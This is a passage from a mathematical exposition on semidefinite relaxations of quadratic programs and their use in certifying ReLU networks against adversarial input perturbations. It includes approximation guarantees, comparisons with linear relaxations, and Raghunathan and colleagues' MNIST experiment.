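The same rounding gives this result. Two rounded signs differ with probability $\theta_{ij}/\pi$, so their product has the average

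$$\mathbb{E}[x_ix_j] = 1 - \frac{2\theta_{ij}}{\pi} = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin P_{ij}.$$

The series $\arcsin t = t + \tfrac16 t^3 + \tfrac{3}{40}t^5 + \dots$ has no negative coefficients. Raising every entry of a positive semidefinite matrix to the same whole power leaves the matrix positive semidefinite, which follows from Schur's product theorem. If $\arcsin[P]$ is the matrix with entries $\arcsin P_{ij}$, then $\arcsin[P] - P \succeq 0$. Since $C \succeq 0$ as well,

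$$\mathbb{E}[x^\top C x] = \frac{2}{\pi}\langle C, \arcsin[P]\rangle \ge \frac{2}{\pi}\langle C, P\rangle.$$

The relaxation's optimum can therefore exceed the true maximum by at most 57%. The survey by Luo and colleagues gives the same ratio for convex constraints on the squares of the variables, such as $x_i^2 \le 1$. For sign vectors, the ratio improves to 0.878 if the off-diagonal entries of $C$ are also all zero or negative, as they are for maximum cut.

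If $C$ has negative eigenvalues, the guarantee takes a weaker form. Let $M$ be the relaxation's optimum and $m$ the optimum of the same relaxation when we minimise instead. A dual certificate for $m$ is a diagonal matrix $D$ with $C - D \succeq 0$ and trace $m$. Every sign vector gives $x^\top D x = m$, so applying Nesterov's bound to $C - D$ yields

$$\text{true maximum} - m \;\ge\; \frac{2}{\pi}(M - m).$$

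The error is at most 36.4% of $M - m$, but this bound can be far larger than the maximum itself. With $M = 1$ and $m = -1000$, the theorem guarantees only that the true maximum is above $-363$. Similarly, when some edges have negative weights, Goemans and Williamson's guarantee holds only after one subtracts the sum of the negative weights from both the cut and the bound.

Nesterov and colleagues improve the accuracy by also using the diagonal of $C$. Their estimate differs from the true maximum by at most $\tfrac{12}{37}$ of the range between the true minimum and maximum. However, the estimate may lie below the true maximum, so it cannot serve as a certificate.

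### Several ellipsoids

Nemirovski, Roos and Terlaky (1999), in *On maximization of quadratic form over intersection of ellipsoids with common center*, consider

$$\text{maximise } x^\top A x \quad \text{subject to } x^\top A_i x \le 1, \quad i = 1,\dots,m,$$

where $A$ is any symmetric matrix, every $A_i$ is positive semidefinite, and the sum of the $A_i$ has only positive eigenvalues. Each constraint describes an ellipsoid centred at the origin, possibly unbounded in some directions, and the condition on the sum makes their intersection bounded. The true maximum is then at least the relaxation's optimum divided by $2\ln(2m^2)$.

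A proof can use random signs in a different way:

1. Take an optimal $P = VV^\top$, where $V$ has $r$ columns. By the Barvinok–Pataki bound, we can choose $P$ with $r \le m$. Rotate the columns so that $V^\top A V$ is diagonal.
2. Let $\xi$ be a vector of $r$ random signs and set $x = V\xi$. Since $\xi_k^2 = 1$, the value $x^\top A x$ is the trace of $V^\top A V$, which equals $\langle A, P\rangle$. The objective loses nothing, whatever the signs.
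3. The constraints hold on average, but a particular $x$ may violate them. Write each $V^\top A_i V$ as a sum of at most $r$ outer products $bb^\top$. The squared lengths of these vectors $b$ add up to $\langle A_i, P\rangle \le 1$. By Hoeffding's inequality, $|b \cdot \xi|$ exceeds $s$ times the length of $b$ with probability at most $2e^{-s^2/2}$. There are at most $mr$ such vectors, so if $s^2 > 2\ln(2mr)$, some choice of signs avoids all these events and gives $x^\top A_i x \le s^2$ for every $i$.
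4. There are finitely many sign vectors, so one of them satisfies $x^\top A_i x \le 2\ln(2m^2)$ for every $i$. Dividing $x$ by the square root of this number makes it feasible and divides the objective by $2\ln(2m^2)$.

For 10 constraints the factor is about 10.6, and for 1,000 it is about 29. Nemirovski and colleagues also show that the logarithmic growth in $m$ is unavoidable for this relaxation. The factor is much larger when the inequalities are reversed. When minimising a convex quadratic function over the points outside $m$ ellipsoids, the relaxation gives a lower bound, and Luo and colleagues list a factor of $27m^2/\pi$.

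### The limits of polynomial-time methods

Another polynomial-time method might have a better ratio for maximum cut, but Håstad proved that guaranteeing more than $\tfrac{16}{17} \approx 0.941$ of the maximum is NP-hard. Whether a method can do better than 0.878 depends on the unique games conjecture. A unique game is a set of constraints on pairs of variables that each take one of $k$ values, where, in each constraint, choosing one variable's value leaves exactly one allowed value for the other. *Approximation Algorithms for Maximum Cut* (2024) states the conjecture this way. For any small $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, there is a $k$ for which it is NP-hard to tell games where at least a fraction $1 - \epsilon$ of the constraints can hold together from games where at most a fraction $\delta$ can.

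Khot, Kindler, Mossel and O'Donnell showed in 2004 that beating $\alpha$ is NP-hard if a version of this conjecture is true. Raghavendra extended the idea in 2008 to a large family of constraint problems, showing that if the conjecture is true, a semidefinite relaxation achieves the best possible ratio for each of them. Briët, Regev and Saket proved without any conjecture that beating $2/\pi$ is NP-hard for positive semidefinite objectives over signs.

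### General quadratic programs

No ratio holds for QCQPs in general, as the triangle shows. If we subtract 2 from the number of crossed edges, the true maximum becomes 0 and the relaxation's optimum becomes $\tfrac14$, so every positive multiple of the bound exceeds the true maximum.

No other polynomial-time relaxation can guarantee that the true maximum is at least a fixed positive fraction of the bound, unless P = NP. With such a guarantee, a positive bound would imply a positive maximum. If the objective is the number of edges crossing a cut minus $k - \tfrac12$, it is positive exactly when the cut crosses at least $k$ edges. The sign of the bound would then show whether such a cut exists, and trying each $k$ would give the exact size of the maximum cut, which is NP-hard to compute.

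Measuring the error against the range from minimum to maximum removes the problem with constants, but a single linear equation can make this measure fail too. Nesterov and colleagues prove this with an equation that only one sign vector satisfies. A small example is

$$\text{maximise } -x_1x_3 \quad \text{subject to } x_1 + 2x_2 + 4x_3 = 3, \quad x_1, x_2, x_3 = \pm 1.$$

Only $(1, -1, 1)$ is feasible, so the maximum and minimum of the objective are both $-1$. In the relaxation, the variables become unit vectors. If $\vec x_2$ is a unit vector with $\vec e \cdot \vec x_2 = \tfrac13$, $\vec x_3 = \vec e - \tfrac23\vec x_2$, and $\vec x_1 = -\vec x_3$, then all three have length one and $\vec x_1 + 2\vec x_2 + 4\vec x_3 = 3\vec e$. The objective is $-\vec x_1 \cdot \vec x_3 = 1$, so the error is 2 although the true range is zero. Multiplying the equation by each variable and adding the results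 to the relaxation would change nothing, because these vectors already satisfy the resulting equations.

Equations of the form $Bx = 0$, whose solutions include the centre of the box, weaken the guarantee less. For a related relaxation over a box with such equations, Nesterov and colleagues prove a guarantee that shrinks only like $1/\ln n$, where $n$ is the number of variables. For general linear constraints, they cite Bellare and Rogaway, who show that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can estimate the maximum of every quadratic function over a box with linear inequalities to within an arbitrarily small fraction of the function's range. Under a stronger assumption, the unavoidable error approaches the whole range as $n$ grows.

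### Ratios and the sign of a margin

The quadratic program for a ReLU network does not meet the hypotheses of any of these theorems. It has linear inequalities such as $y \ge 0$ and $y \ge x$, and equations on products such as $y(y - x) = 0$, whose matrix has a negative eigenvalue. Replacing the variables by signs would violate these constraints, and shrinking a point towards the origin can violate them once the neurons have constant terms or the input box lies away from the origin. One can always round to an input in the box and run the network on it, which gives a feasible point, but none of the theorems relates its margin to the relaxation's optimum. (Some bounds on a network's gradient do optimise over sign vectors.)

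No polynomial-time relaxation can have a ratio guarantee for the margins of all ReLU networks unless P = NP. With such a guarantee, a positive bound would imply a positive worst-case margin, so the sign of the bound would show whether the network is robust, apart from numerical error. But Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete.

Even where a ratio applies to part of the margin, it rarely determines the sign of the worst-case margin. Suppose the margin is $q(x) - 95$, and the maximum of $q$ is at least 0.878 times its relaxation's optimum. If that optimum is 100, the worst-case margin lies between about $-7$ and $5$. If it is 110, the maximum of $q$ is at least 96.6 and the network is not robust. If it is 94, the upper bound alone proves that the network is robust.

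## How does a ReLU network become a quadratic program?

Each neuron in a hidden layer forms a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. In a ReLU network that function is $\max(x, 0)$, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. The weighted sums are already linear, so only the ReLU needs a quadratic description. Raghunathan and colleagues use this one: $z = \max(x, 0)$ exactly when

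$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge x, \qquad z(z - x) = 0.$$

The equation leaves two choices, $z = 0$ and $z = x$. The inequalities require $z$ to be at least as large as both, so it must be the larger of the two. Conversely, $\max(x, 0)$ satisfies all three conditions. All three are needed. Dropping $z \ge 0$ would allow $z = -1$ at $x = -1$, dropping $z \ge x$ would allow $z = 0$ at $x = 2$, and dropping the equation would allow $z$ to be arbitrarily large.

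*On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, 2020) replaces the equality $z(z - x) = 0$ with $z(z - x) \le 0$, which is enough because $z \ge 0$ and $z \ge x$ already make the product nonnegative. In *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (2022), Brown, Schmerling and colleagues split each neuron's input $x$ into a positive part $z$ and a negative part $z - x$, which are nonnegative and have product zero. They credit Raghunathan and colleagues with first lifting a quadratic description of the ReLU to a semidefinite program.

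The bounds on a pixel also become quadratic. The product $(x - l)(x - u)$ is at most zero exactly when $x$ lies between $l$ and $u$, so $l \le x \le u$ is the same as

$$x^2 \le (l + u)x - lu.$$

The program uses the quadratic form because lifting the linear form would put no limit on the matrix entry for $x^2$, as in the earlier interval example.

### One hidden layer

Take a network with $d$ inputs and one hidden layer of $m$ neurons. Let $W$ be the matrix of weights, with row $W_i$ for neuron $i$, so that $z_i = \max(W_i x, 0)$. The score of each class is a weighted sum of the $z_i$, and so is the margin of a wrong class over the right one. Write the margin as $c^\top z$. Its worst case over the allowed inputs is the optimum of

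$$\begin{aligned} \text{maximise } \; & c^\top z \\ \text{subject to } \; & z_i \ge 0, \quad z_i \ge W_i x, \quad z_i^2 = z_i\,(W_i x), && i = 1, \dots, m, \\ & x_j^2 \le (l_j + u_j)x_j - l_j u_j, && j = 1, \dots, d. \end{aligned}$$

This program restates the problem exactly, so it is still hard to solve. There is one program for each wrong class, so a classifier of ten digits has nine for each image, and they differ only in $c$. Most networks also add a constant, called a bias, to each weighted sum, so $W_i x$ becomes $W_i x + b_i$.

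To lift the program, let $v = (1, x, z)$ and write $P[x_j z_i]$ for the entry of $P$ that stands for the product $x_j z_i$, and similarly for the other entries. The relaxation is

$$\begin{aligned} \text{maximise } \; & \textstyle\sum_i c_i P[z_i] \\ \text{subject to } \; & P[z_i] \ge 0, \quad P[z_i] \ge \textstyle\sum_j W_{ij} P[x_j], \quad P[z_i^2] = \textstyle\sum_j W_{ij} P[x_j z_i], \\ & P[x_j^2] \le (l_j + u_j)P[x_j] - l_j u_j, \quad P[1] = 1, \quad P \succeq 0. \end{aligned}$$

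Every run of the network on an allowed input gives a feasible $P$, so the optimum is an upper bound on the worst-case margin. With 784 pixels and 500 hidden neurons, $P$ has 1,285 rows and about 826,000 free entries, but the program has only 2,284 constraints besides $P[1] = 1$ and $P \succeq 0$.

### The sphere

For a single neuron $z = \max(x, 0)$, the relaxation replaces the constant 1, the input and the output by vectors $\vec e$, $\vec x$ and $\vec z$. The value of $x$ is now $\vec e \cdot \vec x$, the height of $\vec x$ along $\vec e$, and the value of $z$ is the height of $\vec z$. The ReLU equation becomes $\vec z \cdot (\vec z - \vec x) = 0$, and completing the square turns it into

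$$\big\| \vec z - \tfrac12 \vec x \big\| = \tfrac12 \|\vec x\|.$$

So $\vec z$ lies on a sphere that has the vector $\vec x$ as a diameter. The centre of the sphere is at height $\tfrac12 x$ and its radius is $\tfrac12\|\vec x\|$, so the highest output that the relaxation allows is

$$z = \tfrac12\big(x + \|\vec x\|\big).$$

The ReLU can be written as $\max(x, 0) = \tfrac12(x + |x|)$. The relaxation replaces $|x|$ with the length of $\vec x$, which is never smaller, so its highest output is $\tfrac12(x + \|\vec x\|)$. This equals the ReLU's output if $\vec x$ lies on the line through $\vec e$. Otherwise $\|\vec x\|$ exceeds $|x|$, and the relaxation's output can be too large by up to half the difference.

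The two linear constraints require $\vec z$ to be at least as high as both the origin and $\vec x$, which cuts off the lower part of the sphere and leaves the top. If Zhang's inequality replaces the equation, $\vec z$ may also lie inside the sphere, and the feasible region becomes a solid spherical cap with the same highest point.

The length of $\vec x$ therefore determines how loose the relaxation is, and the input constraint limits this length. It reads $\|\vec x\|^2 \le (l + u)x - lu$, which describes a ball with the segment from $l\vec e$ to $u\vec e$ as a diameter. At a given $x$, the output can thus be anything up to

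$$z = \tfrac12\Big(x + \sqrt{(l + u)x - lu}\Big).$$

### The linear relaxation

The main rival in 2018 was a linear program. Suppose a neuron's input lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$. The graph of the ReLU over this interval has two straight pieces, from $(l, 0)$ to the origin and from the origin to $(u, u)$. The linear relaxation allows every point between the graph and the straight line joining its two ends:

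$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge x, \qquad z \le \frac{u(x - l)}{u - l}.$$

The region is a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the graph. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) says many verifiers are based on it for that reason.

Relaxing an exact method gives the same triangle. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) introduces a variable $a$ that is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off, and requires $z \ge 0$, $z \ge x$, $z \le ua$ and $z \le x - l(1 - a)$. If $a$ may instead take any value from 0 to 1, the value that allows the largest $z$ is $a = (x - l)/(u - l)$, where the two upper limits are equal and coincide with the line above.

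For a single neuron, the linear (triangle) relaxation is tighter than the semidefinite one. With $l = -1$ and $u = 3$, the upper bound on the neuron's output is $\tfrac34(x + 1)$ for the linear relaxation and $\tfrac12(x + \sqrt{2x + 3})$ for the semidefinite one.

| Input $x$ | ReLU | Linear limit | Semidefinite limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.866 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.618 |
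| 2 | 2 | 2.25 | 2.323 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The semidefinite limit is never below the straight line on any interval of this kind, because it is a concave function of $x$ that equals the line at both ends.

Reading $P$ as a table of averages explains the two numbers at $x = 0$. If the input is $-1$ with probability $\tfrac34$ and $3$ with probability $\tfrac14$, its average is 0 and the average output is 0.75, which is the linear limit. The semidefinite solution corresponds to an input of $\sqrt3$ or $-\sqrt3$ with equal probability. Its average is also 0, its average square is 3, which satisfies the lifted constraint, and the average output is $\tfrac12\sqrt3 \approx 0.866$. This solution is possible even though $-\sqrt3$ lies outside the interval, because the semidefinite program enforces the bounds on $x$ only on average.

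If the interval does not contain 0 in its interior, the neuron is always on or always off, and the linear relaxation is exact. The semidefinite relaxation may not be. For example, for inputs between 1 and 3, it allows an output of 2.118 at $x = 2$, where the true output is 2. Substituting $z = x$ for a neuron that is always on, or $z = 0$ for one that is always off, before lifting avoids this error. Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2026) do this in *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification*, and call these neurons determined and the others undecided.

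### Two neurons

The advantage of the semidefinite relaxation appears when neurons share inputs. Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate this with the problem

$$\text{maximise } \max(x_1 + x_2, 0) + \max(x_1 - x_2, 0) \quad \text{subject to } -1 \le x_1, x_2 \le 1.$$

The objective is convex, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the square. The corners $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ give 2 and the others give 0, so the true maximum is 2.

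The linear bound uses the upper lines $z_1 \le \tfrac12(x_1 + x_2) + 1$ and $z_2 \le \tfrac12(x_1 - x_2) + 1$, since both weighted sums range from $-2$ to $2$. Adding them gives $z_1 + z_2 \le x_1 + 2 \le 3$. The point $x = (1, 0)$, $z = (\tfrac32, \tfrac32)$ is feasible and attains this value, so the bound is 3.

*The semidefinite bound.* The input constraints say that $\vec x_1$ and $\vec x_2$ have length at most 1. Applying the formula for the top of the sphere to each neuron gives

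$$z_1 + z_2 \;\le\; x_1 + \tfrac12\big( \|\vec x_1 + \vec x_2\| + \|\vec x_1 - \vec x_2\| \big).$$

The two lengths on the right are the diagonals of a parallelogram with sides $\vec x_1$ and $\vec x_2$. Their squares add up to $2\|\vec x_1\|^2 + 2\|\vec x_2\|^2 \le 4$, so the lengths add up to at most $2\sqrt2$. Since $x_1 \le 1$, the bound is at most $1 + \sqrt2 \approx 2.414$.

To attain it, take $\vec x_1 = \vec e$ and let $\vec x_2 = \vec f$ be a unit vector at right angles to $\vec e$. Both diagonals then have length $\sqrt2$, and the tops of the two spheres are

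$$\vec z_1 = \tfrac{1 + \sqrt2}{2}\,\vec e + \tfrac12 \vec f, \qquad \vec z_2 = \tfrac{1 + \sqrt2}{2}\,\vec e - \tfrac12 \vec f.$$

The vectors span the plane of $\vec e$ and $\vec f$, so $P$ has rank two. Every inequality in the derivation must hold with equality at an optimal solution, which fixes all the inner products. $P$ is therefore the only optimal matrix, so no optimal solution has rank one. Its first column gives the input $(1, 0)$, at which the network's true value is 2. As with the triangle graph, the relaxation finds an optimal point but overstates its value.

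The linear relaxation gives 3 because it treats each neuron separately. At the input $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, where the true outputs are 1 and 0, it allows both $z_1 = 1.5$ and $z_2 = 1$. In the semidefinite relaxation, $z_1$ can reach 1.5 only if $\vec x_1 + \vec x_2$ has its greatest possible length. That requires $\vec x_1 = \vec x_2$, so $\vec x_1 - \vec x_2$ is zero and $z_2 = 0$.

The remaining error of 0.414 has a different source from the one-neuron error. Splitting the optimal $P$ into two equally likely points gives the inputs $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, both allowed. The first neuron's output should be 2 at $(1, 1)$ but is 1.707, and it should be 0 at $(1, -1)$ but is 0.707. The products $z_1(z_1 - x_1 - x_2)$ are $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$, which average to zero. Brown and colleagues identify this as the general cause of gaps in such relaxations, where a constraint holds for the sum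 of the rank-one pieces but fails for the individual pieces.

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) puts the earlier verifiers based on linear relaxations into a common framework. In its experiments, even the framework's best relaxation did not give tight error bounds.

### Random weights

With more neurons the difference can grow without limit. Raghunathan and colleagues consider a network whose weights are $+1$ or $-1$, chosen at random with equal probability, with every input between $-1$ and $1$ and all the outputs added together. They prove that

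$$\text{linear bound} \ge \tfrac12 md, \qquad \text{semidefinite bound} \le \gamma\,(m\sqrt d + d\sqrt m),$$

where $\gamma$ is a constant that does not depend on the network. The first statement always holds, and the second holds with probability at least $1 - e^{-(d + m)}$.

Each weighted sum ranges from $-d$ to $d$, so when all the inputs are zero, the upper line in the linear relaxation allows each neuron an output of $\tfrac12 d$. The relaxation allows all $m$ neurons to have this output at once.

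The semidefinite bound uses the sphere. Let $\vec a_i = \sum_j W_{ij}\vec x_j$ be the vector for the weighted sum of neuron $i$.

1. The ReLU equation says $\|\vec z_i\|^2 = \vec z_i \cdot \vec a_i$. Adding over the neurons and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $\sum_i \|\vec z_i\|^2 \le \sum_i \|\vec a_i\|^2$.
2. Let $\|W\|$ be the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector. Then $\sum_i \|\vec a_i\|^2 \le \|W\|^2 \sum_j \|\vec x_j\|^2 \le \|W\|^2 d$, because each $\vec x_j$ has length at most 1.
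3. The height of $\vec z_i$ is at most its length. By Cauchy–Schwarz again, the $m$ heights add up to at most $\sqrt m\,\|W\|\sqrt d$.
4. For random signs, $\|W\|$ is at most a constant times $\sqrt m + \sqrt d$ with high probability. Multiplying out gives the result.

For $m = d = 784$, the linear bound is at least 307,000. The stretching factor of such a matrix is typically about 56, so the semidefinite bound is at most about 44,000. If each input's sign is chosen to match the sign of the sum of its weights, the weighted sums add up to roughly 17,500, so the true maximum is usually at least about that large. On these networks the semidefinite bound is of the same order as the true maximum, while the linear bound is too large by a factor that grows like $\sqrt d$ when $m = d$.

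Trained networks have weights of varying size, and the margin subtracts some outputs and adds others. The theorem therefore doesn't predict how well either method will do on a real classifier.

### Several layers

In a deeper network, the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Let $x^{(0)}$ be the image, $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(L)}$ the activations of the hidden layers, and $W^{(i)}$ the weights from layer $i$ to layer $i + 1$. The quadratic program repeats the ReLU constraints for each layer:

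$$x^{(i)}_k \ge 0, \qquad x^{(i)}_k \ge W^{(i-1)}_k x^{(i-1)}, \qquad x^{(i)}_k\big(x^{(i)}_k - W^{(i-1)}_k x^{(i-1)}\big) = 0.$$

The objective is a weighted sum of the values in the last hidden layer. A single matrix $P$ holds the products of all pairs of values in the network, including pairs from distant layers.

Raghunathan and colleagues also add a constraint of the form $(x - l)(x - u) \le 0$ for each activation that feeds into another hidden layer. In the original program these constraints are redundant, provided that $l$ and $u$ are correct, since every run of the network satisfies them. In the relaxation they shorten the vectors that enter the next layer, and a small example shows the effect. Let $x$ lie between $-1$ and $1$, and take

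$$z = \max(x, 0), \qquad w = \max(\tfrac12 - z, 0).$$

The true maximum of $w$ is $\tfrac12$, reached at any $x \le 0$. Without a constraint on the size of $z$, the relaxation allows $\vec x = \vec z = \vec f$, where $\vec f$ is again a unit vector at right angles to $\vec e$. In the averages reading, $x$ and $z$ are both $1$ or both $-1$ with equal probability. The ReLU's output is then negative half the time, which the relaxation allows because the average is 0. The input to the second neuron is $\tfrac12 \vec e - \vec f$, which has length about 1.118, so $w$ can reach $\tfrac12(0.5 + 1.118) = 0.809$ in the relaxation.

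We now add the bounds $0 \le z \le 1$, which lift to $\|\vec z\|^2 \le z$. The squared length of $\tfrac12 \vec e - \vec z$ is $\tfrac14 - z + \|\vec z\|^2$, which is at most $\tfrac14$. Therefore $w \le \tfrac12(\tfrac12 - z + \tfrac12) \le \tfrac12$, and the relaxation is exact. If the margin were $w - 0.6$, the program would certify the network with the bounds and fail without them. A reviewer of Raghunathan and colleagues had asked whether the bounds affect only the solver's speed, and this example shows that they can change the optimum.

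Interval arithmetic gives the bounds $l$ and $u$, one layer at a time. The largest value of a weighted sum uses the upper bound of each input with a positive weight and the lower bound of each input with a negative weight. The smallest value uses the opposite bounds. For example, if two inputs lie in $[0, 1]$ and $[0, 3]$ and have weights $2$ and $-1$, the sum lies between $-3$ and $2$. The ReLU replaces a negative bound with 0, so the activation lies between 0 and 2.

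Tjeng and colleagues note that interval arithmetic gives the exact range in the first hidden layer, where the pixels vary independently. In deeper layers the ranges become too wide. In the two-neuron example, each output lies between 0 and 2, so interval arithmetic puts their sum between 0 and 4, although the sum never exceeds 2. Tjeng and colleagues narrow a range with slower linear programs only when interval arithmetic hasn't shown that the neuron is always on or always off. Dathathri and colleagues take their ranges from bound propagation, which passes linear bounds through the network. Solving a semidefinite program for each end of each range is another option, but Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, rule it out because it takes too much computation.

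When Raghunathan and colleagues removed the constraints on the hidden layers, their method failed to certify more than 90% of test images. The unrestricted lengths can accumulate from layer to layer, as they did from $z$ to $w$. Chiu and colleagues still call tight intermediate bounds critical for deep networks. However, Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) found that the constraints added little accuracy on their networks and made deep programs harder to solve (*Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification*).

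### The 2018 experiment

Raghunathan and colleagues tested the relaxation on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels. An adversary could change each pixel by at most $\varepsilon = 0.1$. They used three networks, none of them trained with the new relaxation:

- a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons, trained to keep an earlier bound on its gradient small;
- a network of the same size, trained by Wong and Kolter to do well under the linear relaxation;
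- a network with hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons, trained on adversarial examples.

The adversarial examples came from projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly steps in the direction that most increases the loss and returns to the allowed box whenever it leaves. During training, the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3.

The certified error is the share of test images that a method fails to certify, so it is an upper bound on the error under the worst allowed attack. The error under an actual attack is a lower bound. The table gives both for the same 1,000 test images.

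| | Gradient-trained | Trained for the linear relaxation | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error found by attack | 15% | 18% | 9% |
| Semidefinite certified error | 20% | 20% | 18% |
| Linear certified error | 97% | 22% | 100% |
| Gradient-bound certified error | 35% | 93% | not applicable |

The linear relaxation and the gradient bound each worked tolerably on the network trained for it and on almost no others. The semidefinite relaxation gave useful results on all three networks. It did slightly better than the linear relaxation on the network trained for that method (20% against 22%), and much better than the gradient bound on its own network (20% against 35%). The gradient bound has no entry for the third network because it applies only to networks with one hidden layer.

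Much of the variation in the linear column comes from how the networks were trained. The linear relaxation is exact for neurons that stay on or stay off throughout the box. On a typical image, 20% of the hidden neurons switched between on and off in the network trained for that relaxation, compared with 75% in the gradient-trained one.

The 100% figure for the adversarially trained network depends partly on the intermediate bounds. Both methods computed these bounds with interval arithmetic, so the comparison is fair, but wide intervals make the triangle relaxation loose. Tighter intervals could have helped either method, though the experiment doesn't show by how much.

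On the adversarially trained network, the true error is between 9% and 18%. The gap comes from the 9% of images, about 90, that the attack failed to break but that received no certificate. After the attack, the right class still led by 4.5 on average on the certified images, but by only 1.2 on the uncertified ones. A stronger attack might have broken some of them, though a small lead doesn't prove that such an attack exists.

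The networks were small even for their time. Another reviewer pointed out that Wong and Kolter had trained a larger network with a certified error of at most 8% under the linear relaxation, and asked why the experiment left it out. Exact methods were also improving. For one convolutional network, whose neurons each respond to a small patch of the image, Tjeng and colleagues found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images at the same $\varepsilon$ and certified the rest. However, Raghunathan and colleagues report that on the gradient-trained network, the exact method had a certified error of 30%, compared with 20% for theirs. An exact method can do worse than a relaxation because it leaves an image undecided when it runs out of time.

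The semidefinite programs took about 25 minutes per image on a four-core processor with the solver Mosek, and the linear ones took about 5 minutes. Running the semidefinite programs for 1,000 images one after another would take more than 17 days.

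## When is the relaxation exact for a ReLU network?

The two-neuron example in the last section had one hidden layer and a gap of 0.414, so the relaxation of a margin can fail to be exact even for a tiny network. Zhang proves exactness for one hidden layer under certain conditions, but for a different problem. It asks for the smallest change to the input that brings the network's output near a chosen target:

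$$\text{minimise } \|x - \hat x\| \quad \text{subject to } \|f(x) - \hat z\| \le \rho.$$

$\hat x$ is the original input, $f(x)$ is the list of activations in the last hidden layer, $\hat z$ is the target and $\rho$ is the permitted distance from it. All distances are Euclidean. Since this is a minimisation, the relaxation gives a lower bound, which proves that no change to the input smaller than that bound reaches the target. Zhang calls the relaxation tight only if it has a unique solution and that solution has rank one, because an interior-point solver would otherwise return a matrix of higher rank.

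### From a target to an attack

An attacker normally wants the smallest change that makes a wrong class score at least as high as the right one. The scores are linear in $f(x)$, so the activations that satisfy this condition form a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. Zhang places a ball of radius $\rho$ inside the half-space, touching the boundary. As $\rho$ grows, the ball fills the half-space, and the smallest change that reaches the ball decreases towards the smallest change that causes a misclassification.

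At a finite radius, an exact solution gives an input that the network misclassifies, although a smaller change might also cause an error. The lower bound at that radius is not a robustness certificate, because activations outside the ball can also give the wrong class and may require a smaller change to the input. Zhang shows that if the relaxation of the attack problem is exact, the relaxation for the ball is also exact in the limit of large $\rho$, but the converse can fail.

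### The hyperboloid

For a single neuron with output $\max(x, 0)$ and a target $\hat z > \rho$, the relaxation replaces $x$ and the output with vectors $\vec x$ and $\vec z$. Its solution has rank one when both vectors lie on the line through $\vec e$, the unit vector that represents the constant 1. Zhang solves the relaxed problem in three steps.

1. Fix $\vec x$. The vector $\vec z$ lies in the solid spherical cap described earlier, cut from a ball with centre $\tfrac12\vec x$ and radius $\tfrac12\|\vec x\|$. If the target $\hat z\vec e$ is above the cap, its distance from the cap is $\|\hat z\vec e - \tfrac12\vec x\| - \tfrac12\|\vec x\|$.
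2. This distance must be at most $\rho$. Doubling both sides gives $\|2\hat z\vec e - \vec x\| - \|\vec x\| \le 2\rho$. Points whose distances from two fixed points differ by a constant form a hyperbola, or in higher dimensions a hyperboloid. The fixed points here are $0$ and $2\hat z\vec e$, so the major axis of the hyperboloid is the line through $\vec e$.
3. Find the allowed $\vec x$ closest to $\hat x\vec e$. The relaxation is exact if this projection lands on the major axis.

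Suppose $\hat x < \hat z - \rho$, so that the input has to move. The relevant sheet of the hyperboloid is shaped like an upside-down bowl with its tip at height $\hat z - \rho$. The original input $\hat x\vec e$ is inside the bowl, on its axis, and has to reach the surface. The tip is the true answer, since an ordinary number can only move along the axis. Near the tip, the bowl curves like a sphere of radius $(\hat z^2 - \rho^2)/\rho$. If $\hat x\vec e$ is within this distance of the tip, the tip is the closest point of the surface and the relaxation is exact. If it is further away, points on the sides are closer, and the relaxation is not exact because it lets the input move off the axis.

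Zhang proves the condition with the S-lemma, which applies because the hyperboloid is a single quadratic constraint. The resulting theorem for one neuron is that the relaxation is tight exactly when

$$\rho \ge |\hat z| \qquad\text{or}\qquad \rho < \frac{\hat z}{1 - \min(0,\, \hat x/\hat z)}.$$

If the target is positive and the input is nonnegative, one of these conditions always holds. If the input is negative instead, the relaxation is not exact for radii from $\hat z^2/(\hat z + |\hat x|)$ up to $\hat z$.

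For target 1 and input $-1$, the band runs from 0.5 up to 1. The input must rise to $1 - \rho$, so the true distance is $2 - \rho$, and inside the band the relaxation gives

$$\sqrt{3 - 3\rho^2}.$$

The bound equals the true distance at $\rho = 0.5$, where both are 1.5, and falls below it once $\rho$ exceeds 0.5. At $\rho = 0.8$ the true distance is 1.2 and the bound is 1.039. As $\rho$ approaches 1, the bound approaches 0 while the true distance approaches 1. At $\rho = 1$ the true distance also drops to 0, because an output of 0 is then close enough to the target.

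Reading the matrix as a table of averages shows how the relaxation reaches 1.039. Its solution at $\rho = 0.8$ corresponds to two equally likely inputs, about 0.469 and $-1.029$, with outputs of about 0.490 and $-0.010$. The second input is very close to the original. Its output is too far from the target, but the first input's output is closer than it needs to be, and the average squared distance from the target is exactly $0.8^2$.

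### One hidden layer

For a whole layer, each neuron gives its own hyperboloid, and the inputs must satisfy all of them together. Zhang no longer has an exact characterisation, only conditions that are sufficient. Let $W$ be the weight matrix, let $\hat z_{\min}$ be the smallest entry of the target, and let

$$\kappa = \|W\|^2\, \big\|(WW^\top)^{-1}\big\|_\infty,$$

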